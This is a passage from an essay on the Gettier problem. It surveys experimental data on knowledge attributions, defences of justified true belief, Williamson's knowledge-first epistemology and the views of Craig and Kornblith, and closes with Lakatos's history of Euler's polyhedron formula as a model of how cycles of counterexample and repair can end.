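Nearby fakes lowered the share of people who attributed knowledge in every story, by between 11 and 17 percentage points. For Darrel's squirrel, the drop was about as large as in the original experiment, which was too small to show that the drop was real. So nearby fakes seem to make people less willing to attribute knowledge, as Goldman thought. But most people still said that Darrel knows, and they were almost evenly split on whether Gerald does.

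The other columns show how noisy this evidence is. Nearly two thirds of people denied that the shopper knows she has a diamond even when the story contained no fakes, perhaps because they doubt that anyone can recognise a diamond by eye. And 18% said that characters knew things that were false. These respondents had all passed a comprehension check, which almost half of the original 9,440 had not.

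The evidence therefore supports some, but not all, of the verdicts philosophers have used. When someone reasons from misleading evidence to a conclusion that is true for an unrelated reason, most people in most places deny that the person knows, provided that the question excludes the loose sense of "know". People do not agree on whether someone who picks out a real thing among fakes knows that it is real, so there is no shared verdict that a definition must match.

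### Keeping JTB and overruling the verdict

Even a verdict that nearly everyone shares could be wrong. Weatherson's 2003 paper argues that some of people's firmest verdicts are mistaken, and that respecting these would require us to abandon a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and arbitrary one. JTB is simple and gives the right answer about the great majority of beliefs, while the definitions philosophers have offered instead are longer and harder to apply. So Weatherson suggests that epistemologists should perhaps have tried to explain why Gettier's stories mislead people, instead of trying to repair the definition.

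The history of the word "fish" shows how such a correction can work. People once called whales fish. Biologists found a simpler and more useful way of grouping animals and concluded that people had been wrong about whales, rather than looking for a definition of fish that included them. In the same way, "knowledge" might stand for justified true belief even though people refuse to apply it to Smith.

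To overrule the verdict that Smith doesn't know, a defender of JTB needs to explain why people would get it wrong. Biologists can explain that people called whales fish because whales look like fish, but Weatherson's argument lacks an equally good explanation. Someone who learns that whales breathe air and suckle their young is usually willing to stop calling them fish, but epistemologists have understood the attractions of JTB for sixty years, and nearly all of them still deny that Smith knows. Machery and colleagues also found that reflective people were more likely to deny knowledge, which we would not expect if the verdict were a careless slip.

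Simplicity alone would also favor defining knowledge as true belief, which is simpler than JTB. The reason to reject that definition is the verdict that William did not know his coin would land tails. If a philosopher may overrule the verdict about Smith for the sake of a simple theory, somebody else may overrule the one about William. Weatherson can fairly answer that lucky guesses are common and Gettier cases are rare, so a theory that gets lucky guesses wrong makes many more mistakes. His position then depends on weighing his theory's simplicity against the few cases it gets wrong, where it contradicts almost everybody's verdict.

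### Knowing by luck

Hetherington defends JTB, or something close to it, in a different way. He argues that people in Gettier cases do have knowledge and were lucky to get it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Brian Skyrms's that illustrates the idea. A pyromaniac takes out a match of a brand that has always worked, and believes for good reason that it will light. This match has impurities and would normally have failed, but a rare burst of radiation sets it alight just as he strikes it. On Hetherington's view, he knew that it would light, although he very nearly did not know. Hetherington suggests that people deny this because they confuse nearly failing to know with failing to know.

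This has some appeal, because other achievements can be lucky. A goalkeeper who slips and stops the ball with his knee has still made a save. And as Church's examples showed, a person can be lucky to see something, or lucky to survive to see it, and still know it.

But the experiments count against Hetherington's explanation of the verdict. In the version where the thief tried to steal Emma's diamond, she nearly failed to know that she had one, and more than 80% of people said that she knew. People mostly denied that she knew when the thief took a fake and her grandmother's diamond made her belief true. So people seem able to distinguish someone who almost lacked knowledge from someone who lacked it. If their verdicts about Smith and the pyromaniac are mistaken, they must be making some other mistake.

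Hetherington's idea fits the barn case better. Henry could easily have looked at a fake, but he looked at a real barn and recognised it. Many people and most of the epistemologists surveyed seem willing to call this knowledge. It is natural to say that Henry nearly didn't know, but not to say this of Smith, whose reasons had nothing to do with where Brown was.

### Fitting the mistakes

If some verdicts are wrong, a definition that agrees with all of them must be wrong too. An example with prices shows how much damage one mistake can do. A shop sells apples at 2 euros a kilo. A customer who has not seen the price notes down what other people pay: 2 euros for one kilo, 4 for two, 7 for three and 8 for four. The third note is a mistake, since three kilos cost 6 euros. The rule "multiply the weight by 2" agrees with three of the notes and misses the other by 1 euro. But a customer who insists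 on agreeing with every note can use a longer rule, where *x* is the weight in kilos:

price = 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(4 − *x*)/2

The added part is zero for one, two and four kilos and 1 euro for three, so the longer rule matches all four notes. But it gives 4 euros for five kilos, which really cost 10, and minus 8 euros for six. By changing the rule to fit one mistake, the customer has made it wrong for weights that nobody has bought yet.

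In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that philosophers are prone to what statisticians call overfitting, because they treat verdicts about cases as data and complicate their theories to fit each one. He also argues that we should expect some of these verdicts to be mistaken, because people judge cases with heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes go wrong. Most people share the same heuristics, so when one goes wrong, nearly everyone may make the same mistake. Agreement at 23 sites therefore does not show that a verdict is right, just as a straight stick half in water looks bent to people in every country.

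The barn case may be an example of overfitting. If Henry does know that he is looking at a barn, Goldman was wrong to add a condition about relevant alternatives to exclude him, and we would expect that condition and its successors to misclassify other cases. Safety does seem to misclassify Comesaña's party guest, who apparently knows where the party is but could easily have been mistaken.

Failure on new cases does not prove overfitting, though, because a definition that was too simple would fail on them too. To tell which fault a definition has, philosophers would need to test simple and complicated definitions on stories that nobody had in mind when writing those definitions. If the complicated ones did worse, that would be good evidence that they had been fitted to mistaken verdicts.

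Gettier's verdict looks much less like the customer's misread price. Philosophers reach the same verdict about Smith's coins, the sheep behind the hill and Mary's husband, and most other people reach it about Bob's car and Paul's wife. Similarly, if the customer had noted 7 euros for three kilos on twenty different days, and found that slightly smaller and larger bags also cost more than expected, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the shop did not charge 2 euros a kilo. Williamson himself accepts that Gettier refuted JTB, and his own theory does not define knowledge.

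Anyone whose theory faces a counterexample could blame the verdict on a faulty heuristic, so the charge is convincing only if the critic identifies the heuristic and shows that it goes wrong in other cases, where the answer can be checked independently. Physicists can show that a stick that looks bent in water is straight by taking it out, but nobody has an equally direct way to check whether Smith knows.

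### Which definitions would recover?

Suppose philosophers kept the verdict about Smith but stopped relying on the one about Henry. The most famous objection to Goldman's causal theory would disappear, but Church's museum visitor, who saw only a mirror image of the spring, would still refute a simple version of the theory. The sheep and Dr Lamb's student would still be problems for Clark's condition against false grounds. Simple reliabilism would still conflict with the verdict about Smith, because it counts him as knowing.

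Sosa's definition of knowledge as apt belief would gain the most. It implies that Henry knows, which had seemed its most awkward consequence, and Sosa's critics would no longer have a reason to add a safety condition to exclude Henry. The objection about Jenny and the stranger would remain, and so would the difficulty of explaining "because of".

Mistaken verdicts could therefore explain part of the cycle, especially the long effort to exclude Henry without excluding people who plainly know. They could not explain the failures that came before the barn case, or the vague words that the later definitions depend on. The experiments described here also covered only a small share of the stories. None included Mrs Grabit, Temp's thermometer or the prunes in the jar, so philosophers who use those cases still rely on their own verdicts.

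## Should philosophers stop looking for a definition?

Timothy Williamson accepts that Gettier refuted JTB, but he does not expect anyone to find a replacement definition. *Knowledge and Its Limits* (Williamson 2002, first published in 2000) argues that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge in terms of belief. They should start from knowledge and use it to explain belief, evidence and justification. Philosophers call this approach knowledge-first epistemology. Edward Craig instead asked why people need a concept of knowledge at all, and Hilary Kornblith proposed studying knowledge the way chemists study gold.

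### Red, coloured and the missing X

Most definitions since 1963 have had the form "true belief plus X". The reasoning is that knowledge requires true belief, but true belief is not enough, so something must make up the difference. Williamson denies that this follows. Everything red is coloured, and not everything coloured is red, but nobody can get "red" by adding something to "coloured" unless the addition mentions red again. For example, a thing is red if it is coloured and, if it is coloured, it is red. Likewise, a person knows that P if P is true, the person believes it, and, if both of those hold, the person knows it. That is correct in every possible case, but useless as a definition because it contains the word "knows".

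Williamson argues that even if the failed definitions of knowledge came close, a slightly better one need not succeed. He gives the example of defining a person's parent as an ancestor who is not also an ancestor of another of that person's ancestors. This works for almost every family, but it fails if a man has a son with his own daughter. He is the boy's parent, but the definition excludes him because he is also an ancestor of the boy's mother.

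No definition in terms of ancestry alone can do better. The man and his daughter's mother are both ancestors of the daughter and of the boy, so any condition about ancestry that holds between him and the boy also holds between her and the boy. Yet he is the boy's father, and she is only his grandmother. A definition can therefore be right in nearly every case even if no similar definition is correct.

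Gettier's cases support a similar argument about knowledge. Smith's belief about the coins and an ordinary person's belief about the coins in her own pocket are both justified and true, but only she has knowledge. So no definition that uses only belief, truth and justification can be right, however one combines them. But a philosopher can always add another notion, such as causation or skill, and then critics need a new pair of cases. Williamson has no argument like the one about parents that covers every notion a definition might use.

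Williamson does have more general reasons for pessimism. In "A State of Mind", the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he points out that not every concept can be defined in more basic terms, because the definitions would never come to an end. He regards "bachelor", which does have a definition, as an oddity. Philosophers who tried to define "means" and "causes" met the same run of counterexamples as those who tried to define "knows". He also asks why anybody would care about knowledge if it were a long list of conditions that philosophers had assembled to deal with odd cases. Finally, he notes that decades of increasingly complex definitions have fallen to increasingly complex counterexamples, as one would expect if there is no definition to find.

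### What past failure is evidence of

In *What is Knowledge?*, Cassam (2009) objects that fifty years is not long in philosophy, and that Williamson would have to argue, not just assume, that every existing definition has failed. He also doubts the comparison with red. Since John Locke, philosophers who break concepts down into parts have said that only complex concepts have parts, and red is their standard example of a simple concept. The failure to define "red" therefore shows little about "knows" unless "knows" is simple too.

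A long record of failure does not by itself show whether a task is impossible or only hard. For some two thousand years, mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there is none. Mathematicians also failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

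The failures to define knowledge are also less independent than they look, because many of the definitions share a flaw. They define knowledge as true belief plus some X that a false belief can also have, and Zagzebski's recipe produces a counterexample to any definition of that kind. Their failure tells us little about definitions such as Sosa's, on which a false belief cannot have X.

The surviving definitions provide better evidence for Williamson's view because they rely on words such as "near" and "because of", which are hard to apply to disputed cases without first deciding whether the person knows. We would expect this if, as with red, only circular definitions were correct, but also if nobody had yet explained "because of" well enough. The record of attempts makes it reasonable to think a correct definition unlikely, especially one like those already tried, but it does not show that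 there is none.

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls that the search already looked hopeless to him as a student in the 1970s. Somebody would propose a definition, somebody else would find a counterexample, and a new clause would be added. He did not think the definitions were getting closer to what people have in mind when they say "know". They had become so complicated that nobody could have used the word with one of them in mind. He adds that the lack of a definition was not enough to make knowledge important, since most words have no definition either.

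One could conclude instead that philosophers should do without the concept of knowledge. In 1990 Williamson suggested that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett use knowledge to explain why people cannot choose what to believe. Bennett answered that he had managed without the concept for his whole career, and advised Williamson to do the same. To show that Bennett was wrong, Williamson needed a positive theory in which knowledge helped to explain something.

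### Knowing as a state of mind

A mental state is factive if you can have it only towards something true. Nobody can remember that it rained yesterday unless it did, but people can hope or believe that it rained when it did not. Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state. If you see that it is raining, or remember that it was, then you know it, just as anything red or green is coloured.

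The word "mental" is essential here. Believing something truly is also factive, and everyone who knows something believes it truly. If true belief were a mental state, it would be the most general factive one, and every lucky guess would be knowledge on this account. Williamson holds that true belief combines a mental state with a fact about the world, such as the weather. He also has to explain how true belief can lie between two mental states, knowing and believing, without being one itself. Similarly, being an equilateral triangle and being a triangle are both geometrical properties, but between them lies the property of being a triangle whose sides look equal to the naked eye, which is not purely geometrical because it depends on human eyesight.

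Most philosophers would have said that knowing is a state of mind combined with a fact about the world. In a review of *Williamson on Knowledge*, a volume of essays by critics with Williamson's replies, Moretti lists Elizabeth Fricker, Frank Jackson and Ernest Sosa among those who attack Williamson's claim that knowing is purely mental. Williamson argues that we learn what a mental state is from examples such as believing, wanting and being in pain, and that knowing is similar enough to count as one unless somebody gives a good reason to exclude it. Cassam doubts that we learn anything so definite from the examples. We may learn that knowing involves the mind without learning whether it involves anything else.

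The disagreement matters because Williamson also uses this claim to argue against definitions. Every standard definition of knowledge mentions truth, which is not a mental concept. If "knows" is a purely mental concept, it cannot be the concept that any of these definitions expresses. Cassam applies the same reasoning to "bachelor", a concept about marital status. "Man" is not such a concept, so "bachelor" and "unmarried man" would have to be different concepts. That conclusion is wrong because "bachelor" is not about marital status alone. An opponent can likewise say that "knows" is not purely mental, so the argument will convince only people who already accept Williamson's view of knowing.

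### Is this a definition after all?

Williamson's theory implies that a person knows that P if and only if the person is in some factive mental state towards P. That looks like a definition, and Cassam said it was one in his essay for *Williamson on Knowledge*. Black (2010) sets out the exchange in a review of the book. Williamson explains what a factive mental state is, and which verbs stand for one, without using the word "knowledge", and then uses those verbs to explain knowledge. Cassam argued that Williamson has therefore defined knowledge in more basic terms after all.

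Williamson replied by separating two kinds of explanation. One kind gives a newcomer enough to start using a word, for example by pointing to cases. He explained factive mental states this way, and one can explain knowledge this way too. The other kind is a theory of what something is. He held that a good theory of knowledge would have to use the notion of a factive mental state, and vice versa, so neither notion is more basic.

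This reply may show that the theory does not reduce knowledge to something simpler, but the theory is still open to counterexamples. Williamson states a condition meant to hold in every possible case, so a single case of seeing or remembering without knowing would refute it, just as Gettier's cases refuted JTB. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State Been Disproved?* (2021) sorts the attacks into two kinds. Some critics look for a factive mental state that is not a case of knowing. Others accept that the state is knowing by Williamson's standards but argue that it can occur without belief.

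One proposed case involves someone who looks at real rain but has good reason to think she is hallucinating. Critics say that she sees that it is raining but does not know it. Williamson answers that she sees the rain but does not see *that* it is raining. This distinction is real, since someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess but cannot see that she is playing chess.

The reply is less helpful in harder cases, such as Henry's among the fake barns. By Williamson's theory, Henry sees that the thing in front of him is a barn only if he knows that it is one. Otherwise, he merely sees a barn. To find out which is true, we would have to decide whether he knows.

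Regret raises a similar problem, since Williamson counts regretting that something is so as a factive attitude. Paul, in the experiments, was right only by luck that his wife was in hospital. Suppose that he had asked her to work late, and now regrets that she is in hospital. On Williamson's view, if Paul regrets this, he must know it, but most people deny that he knows it. Williamson could reply that Paul only seems to regret it, and Cassam notes that the American philosopher Peter Unger also held that regretting something requires knowing it. But then we have to decide whether Paul knows before we can say whether he regrets, so we cannot use the theory to decide whether he knows.

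### Evidence as what one knows

The rest of Williamson's theory depends less on this dispute. He holds that a person's evidence is everything the person knows, and nothing else. In his main example, someone watches a film of balls being drawn from a bag, each put back before the next draw. Every ball so far has been red, so she concludes that the next one in the film was red too. Her belief is justified and true. But before she sees the draw, her evidence leaves open that the ball was black, so it does not include the fact that the ball was red. Williamson argues that this fact is missing from her evidence because she does not know it. If justified true belief were enough for evidence, she could use this conclusion as evidence for another, that one for a third, and so on, and her evidence would grow without her watching more of the film.

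On this view, knowledge justifies beliefs that fall short of knowledge. If I know that a man crept out of a room with a bloody knife shortly before somebody found a body there, I may be justified in believing that he is a murderer, even if he is innocent. Williamson also explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, for instance by relying on it when deciding what to do. He therefore regards a belief that is not knowledge as a failed attempt at knowing.

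According to Moretti, critics have objected to the theory's claim about evidence more than to almost any other part of it. Goldman proposed that a person's evidence includes whatever their experience justifies them in believing without inference. On that view, evidence can be false, and people can overlook it. Moretti thinks this fits ordinary ways of talking better. Williamson has a good answer about falsehood. If a lying witness says that the accused was asleep, the evidence includes the fact that the witness said so, but not that the accused was asleep. Otherwise, the evidence would rule out the truth.

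Tony Brueckner's objection is harder to answer. Suppose I can see that a cup is red. On Williamson's theory, my evidence that it is red includes the fact that it is red, and I am justified in believing this because I know it. Brueckner asked what evidence enabled me to know it. Williamson replied that there is none, because having the evidence and having the knowledge are the same thing. Anyone who thinks people can tell the colours of things from how they look will feel that this reply leaves out the interesting part, which is how the cup's appearance lets me know its colour.

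Williamson might be right that a person's evidence is what they know, even if somebody later defined knowledge. If knowledge is apt belief, as Sosa holds, then a person's evidence would be whatever they aptly believe. This would be circular only if the definition of knowledge mentioned evidence or justification. So the successes of knowledge-first epistemology are reasons to use the notion of knowledge, but not to think that it has no definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson has no very straightforward argument for putting knowledge first, and his case consists mostly of showing how well the approach works.

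### Safety without a definition

Williamson also requires known beliefs to be safe, without saying exactly which possible cases are near enough to matter. He compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but only the ball in the hole is safe from falling. Williamson concedes that there may be no way to specify how similar a case must be without using the word "know". He does not think this makes the requirement empty. Historians sensibly ask which of their sources are reliable, although nobody has a precise definition of "reliable".

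The safety requirement leads to conclusions unrelated to Gettier's problem. Suppose I judge by eye that a tree is at most fifty feet high, and it is exactly fifty feet. If it had been an inch taller, it would have looked the same, and my belief would have been the same but false. My belief is therefore unsafe, and I do not know that the tree is at most fifty feet high. If the tree is thirty feet high, I do know. Knowledge that comes from imprecise eyesight needs a margin for error. A person can therefore know something without being in a position to know that they know it, because knowing that they know it would need a further margin.

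One can accept all this without first measuring the distance between possible worlds. A world where a fifty-foot tree is an inch taller or shorter is nearby by any standard. Difficulties arise only in cases such as Comesaña's Halloween party, where people disagree about what could easily have happened. In those cases, Williamson's safety requirement helps no more than Pritchard's.

### Why doesn't Smith know?

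A theory might explain why Smith lacks knowledge without defining knowledge, and Williamson's theory gives part of such an explanation. Smith infers the Barcelona proposition from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. That claim is false, so Smith does not know it, and it is not part of his evidence. He therefore had no right to use it as a premise.

This works for both of Gettier's cases, but not for all the later ones. Dr Lamb can know everything she relies on about how Linus behaved with the Lamborghini. That knowledge justifies her true conclusion that he owns it, but she still does not know that he does. James did not reason from anything when he took the robot for a dog. The theory implies that neither of them is in a factive mental state towards the truth they believe, but this only repeats that they do not know it.

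Williamson does not regard this as a fault. He thinks applying a vague concept takes good judgement about particular cases, and that people do not need to derive their verdicts from a general principle. Still, Sosa can explain more about Dr Lamb, who is right because of a will that nobody has opened, not because of her skill in judging who owns what. This gives his account an advantage over Williamson's, even if nobody can yet explain "because of" in every case.

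Cassam offers another way to explain knowledge without defining it. If somebody knows that there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden, we can ask how they know. "I can see it" and "I can hear it" are good answers, but "I guessed" is not. On his account, knowing something is being in a state that people can reach by seeing, reading, calculating and other means on an open-ended list. If we ask how Dr Lamb knows that Linus owned the car, the natural answer is "She saw the title and the car in his garage". But the title belonged to a cousin with the same name, so this answer does not explain how she could have found out that Linus himself owned the car. Philosophers can look for such an explanation in each new case, though they still have to judge which answers are good.

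### Choosing whom to ask

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig began with what the concept of knowledge does for people. People depend on one another for information, and they need a way to tell whom to ask. Hannon's encyclopedia entry *Knowledge, Concept of* describes Craig's central idea as the hypothesis that the concept of knowledge lets people identify reliable informants. Hannon also reports that "know" is one of the ten most common verbs in English, and that linguists count it among the very few words with an equivalent in every language. This suggests that the word meets a need all societies share, and the need for good informants is a plausible candidate.

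Craig's approach explains why people should care about luck. A traveller deciding whom to ask about the road ahead wants somebody whose answer is likely to be right, and she has to choose before she finds out whether it is. A person who is right by coincidence, as Smith was, is no use to her, because she has no reason to expect the coincidence. This gives a reason for Gettier's verdict, which Williamson's theory mostly takes for granted.

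It may also help with Henry's case. A traveller who has heard about the fake barns should not rely on Henry's word about barns in that district. But a traveller who wants to know about the building Henry is looking at would get the right answer from him, and Henry got it by looking. If the point of the concept supports both verdicts, it is not surprising that people disagree about the case.

Craig's account is open to counterexamples, as he expected. A smuggler may know exactly where he hid the boat and never tell anybody, which makes him a useless informant. One such person would be enough to refute a traditional definition. Craig can say that people first needed the concept to pick out informants and later applied it more widely, to anyone in a similar position to a good informant. But his account then sets no exact limit on the wider use, so it cannot settle many of the disputed cases.

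Williamson makes a different complaint, about Craig's starting point. Craig begins with people's need for true beliefs about their surroundings, and Williamson sees no reason to treat that need as more basic than their need for knowledge of them. If the theorist may assume a need for something more specific than useful states of mind, he asks, why should it be true belief rather than knowledge? But Craig is trying to explain where the concept of knowledge comes from, and he would explain less if he started with a need for knowledge.

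### Knowledge as a natural kind

Hilary Kornblith, in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), argued that philosophers should study knowledge itself, not the concept of knowledge. He regards knowledge as a natural kind, a category that, like gold, exists in nature whatever people think about it. People collected gold long before anyone knew it was the element with atomic number 79. They started from samples that seemed clearly to be gold, and chemists later found out what those samples had in common. Some things that looked like gold turned out not to be gold, but this did not refute the chemists' account.

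On this view, verdicts about invented cases help pick out the first samples of knowledge, and after that the work is scientific. Kornblith relied on studies of animal behaviour, in which scientists use what animals know to explain how they find food and avoid predators. He concluded that knowledge is reliably produced true belief. That is close to the simple reliabilism that counts Smith as knowing about Barcelona. Kornblith does not have to treat the Smith case as a refutation, because he expects some verdicts to go against his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

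The comparison with gold is only as strong as the evidence that knowledge is a single natural kind. Gold's atomic number explains why it is heavy, soft and slow to tarnish. Knowledge would similarly need to explain features of behaviour that true belief alone does not.

One of Williamson's examples suggests that knowledge is harder to lose than mere true belief. Some hunters see a deer go behind a rock, and they have to keep track of it for several minutes to kill it. If they know where it is, they are more likely to go on having true beliefs about it than if they merely have a true belief now, because new evidence is more likely to undermine a true belief that is not knowledge.

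If this is what makes knowledge a kind worth studying, it is a reason to exclude Smith's belief about Barcelona. The belief is true, but he will give it up as soon as he learns that Jones's car is rented. A scientist predicting what Smith will go on believing would have reason to group him separately from somebody who has had a postcard from Brown. So Kornblith's method might support Gettier's verdict better than Kornblith's own definition does. To find out, somebody would have to compare how long lucky and non-lucky true beliefs last, and how well people act on them.

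Craig and Kornblith both give philosophers a principled reason to reject some verdicts about cases. Craig can ask whether a verdict fits the purpose of the concept, and Kornblith can ask whether it fits the best explanation of behaviour. But both have to give up the idea that one clear case can refute a definition, which is what made Gettier's three-page paper so effective.

### How philosophers divide

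In their 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether knowledge is justified true belief, has some other analysis, or has no analysis. No answer had a majority. Roughly a third favoured another analysis, about a quarter favoured the justified true belief definition that Gettier attacked, and about 15% agreed with Williamson that knowledge has no analysis. The survey covered philosophers of every speciality, not just epistemologists.

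## When does a cycle of counterexample and repair come to an end?

Kelly Becker (2019) argues in *Post-Gettier Epistemology*, a chapter of Becker and Thomson's *The Cambridge History of Philosophy, 1945–2015*, that the sixty years spent trying to define knowledge were worthwhile even if no one ever succeeds. Becker admits that inventing ever cleverer counterexamples can look like a contest nobody wins, and that many philosophers have given up on analysis for this reason. But Becker thinks philosophers learned a lot from the failures, because each one forced them to think about knowledge in a new way.

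### What the failures taught

Some of what epistemologists learned will hold whether or not knowledge has a definition. They now distinguish between being able to give reasons for a belief and having formed it reliably. They also distinguish between the probability of being wrong and how easily one could have been wrong.

Philosophers are still proposing repairs. Becker's *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, which a journal accepted in 2025, offers another version of sensitivity, 44 years after Nozick's book. Nozick's version has a problem with what people know about their own beliefs. Suppose Ana sees her bicycle in the yard and believes that she is not mistaken about this. If she were mistaken, she would still believe that she was not. So by Nozick's condition she can know where her bicycle is without knowing that she is right about it. Becker's version builds on Fred Dretske's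 work from 1971 and applies the condition to a person's reasons instead of their beliefs.

John Greco (2015), in an article also called *Post-Gettier Epistemology*, agrees that epistemology is flourishing without an accepted definition, but he credits a change of method. He argues that for about 25 years after Gettier's paper, philosophers judged a theory of knowledge mainly by whether it matched their verdicts about cases. They could match more and more verdicts without explaining any of them, and their definitions became longer and more arbitrary.

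Greco adds that a verdict is often ambiguous. Suppose an event organiser phones to ask how many people have come to a party, and an employee answers that there are three people in the room when there are more than a hundred. The answer is misleading but true, because a room with a hundred people in it has three people in it, yet many people would call it false. Likewise, someone who objects to the sentence "Henry knows that it is a barn" may think it false, or may only think it misleading when there are fakes all around. Two philosophers can therefore share the reaction and draw opposite conclusions about whether a definition must exclude Henry's belief.

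Greco reports that epistemologists now also ask whether a theory explains general facts about knowledge. For example, knowledge seems more valuable than mere true belief. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and "You didn't know that" is a fair criticism of someone who acted on a guess. People also need a concept of knowledge for some purpose, which Craig thought was to pick out good informants.

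Greco uses this last idea to choose between safety and sensitivity. Suppose none of ten assassins is in a room, though any of them could easily have been. An informant would recognise only Mr Near, the one who could most easily have come. She believes, correctly, that the room contains no assassin. Her belief is sensitive, because in the nearest world where it is false, Mr Near is there and she recognises him. But it is not safe, because any of the other nine could easily have been there and she would not have recognised him. She is therefore a poor informant about assassins, so if knowing makes someone a good informant, knowledge requires safety.

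For this argument, we need to ask only how often people would go wrong by trusting the woman, not whether she knows. But the same standard gives the wrong result about Temp, the man with the broken thermometer and the hidden helper. Anyone who asked Temp for the temperature would always get the right answer, yet he does not know it. So considering the purpose of knowledge helps us choose between two conditions, but it does not give us a definition.

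### Corners, edges and faces

Some cycles of counterexample and repair in other fields have ended. The best-known account of one is *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963), which appeared a month before Gettier's paper. It concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In 1750 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811, and many readers thought it had settled the matter.

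Almost at once, the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published exceptions. He found one in a friend's mineral collection, where some transparent crystals had another crystal inside. A cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 4. He also described a picture frame made of four pieces that meet in slanting joints, and a small cube standing in the middle of the top of a larger one.

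| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | Corners − edges + faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube on a larger cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

Lakatos tells the story as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with the real history in the footnotes. He calls it a "rationally reconstructed" history and admits that at one point it departs from what happened, so it is better evidence of how such a cycle can end than of how this one ended.

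Many mathematicians tried to protect the formula by changing the definition of a polyhedron. As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières insisted that the hollow cube was two polyhedra, one inside the other, and found a different reason to reject the picture frame. One of Lakatos's pupils adds a clause to the definition after each new exception. Another sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds. No counterexample could then refute the formula, but the definition would be as uninformative as defining knowledge as justified true belief that is not a Gettier case.

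Other mathematicians accepted the exceptions and listed them. The formula then held for all polyhedra except those with hollows, tunnels and so on. Lhuilier and his editor seem to have believed that their list was complete, but twenty years later Johann Hessel pointed out that two triangular pyramids joined along one edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.

A more cautious response was to claim the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes. But this excludes many solids that obey the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, has a dent and gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

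### How the proof showed which condition to add

These responses resemble the first repairs to the definition of knowledge, but the mathematicians also had Cauchy's proof. Applied to a cube, it goes like this:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and has a rubber skin. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There are now 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a line between opposite corners of each face, to divide it into triangles. Each line adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. With five lines, it is 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
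3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Removing a triangle takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner. Both leave the total unchanged. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The total for the flat network was therefore 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2. None of these steps seems to depend on the solid being a cube.

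The picture frame fails at step 1, because if you cut out one of its faces, you cannot stretch the rest flat without tearing it. Only a solid that you could inflate into a ball passes this step, and the frame would inflate into a ring. The hollow cube also fails, because cutting a face from the outer cube leaves the inner one closed. So the proof covers only solids that can be stretched flat after losing a face, which Lakatos calls "simple". This one condition comes from the proof itself and excludes both exceptions.

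The small cube on top of the larger one is simple in this sense, but step 2 fails for it. The small cube covers the middle of the larger cube's top, leaving a face shaped like a square ring. A line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge does not divide the ring in two, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that every line between two corners of a face divides that face in two. With both conditions, the total is always 2.

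The proof shows that the trouble comes from the ring-shaped face. Somebody who looked only at the solid might instead have required, for example, that no solid stand on top of another. That would wrongly exclude a house shape, in which a pyramid covers the whole top of a cube. The house has no ring-shaped face, and it gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

Lakatos also distinguishes counterexamples to a step of the proof from counterexamples to its conclusion. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flat network in step 3 takes away a face but no edge, so the total falls to 0. This exposes a fault in a careless version of the proof, but the formula still holds for the cube. The repair is to remove the triangles in a suitable order, and in 1941 Hans Reichardt proved that such an order always exists. The distinction usually can't be drawn in the search for a definition of knowledge, because a definition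 is just a list of conditions, with no steps leading to them. The story of Mrs Grabit's invented twin therefore shows that a definition is wrong without showing where the mistake came in.

The proof did not end the cycle immediately. A cylinder has no corners, two circular edges and three faces (a top, a bottom and a curved side), so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. You can remove its top and stretch the rest flat. It also meets the second condition, but only because it has no corners and therefore no line between corners that fails to divide a face. One of the pupils protests that the cylinder is a joke, but it exposes Cauchy's unstated assumption that the faces can be divided into triangles. Adding that assumption removes the problem.

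### When the exceptions become part of the theory

Lakatos's pupils eventually find a formula that covers the exceptions too. In a slightly simplified form, each separate surface of a solid contributes

2 − 2*t* + *r*

to the total, where *t* is the number of tunnels through it and *r* is the number of extra lines needed to cut open its ring-shaped faces. The picture frame has one tunnel, so its total is 2 − 2 = 0. The hollow cube has an outer and an inner surface, which give 2 + 2 = 4. The small cube on the larger one has a ring-shaped face that one line would cut open, so its total is 2 + 1 = 3. Lhuilier had published a similar formula, with some mistakes, along with his exceptions.

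With this formula, there is no need to argue about whether a picture frame is a genuine polyhedron. The exceptions now fit a general rule, which also gives the right answer for solids that were not used to find it. A square frame carved from a single block has one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so the formula gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, and counting vertices, edges and faces gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The clauses that Lehrer and Paxson added to their definition of a defeater dealt with the cases of Mrs Grabit and the professor's birthplace, but they did not lead to anything comparable.

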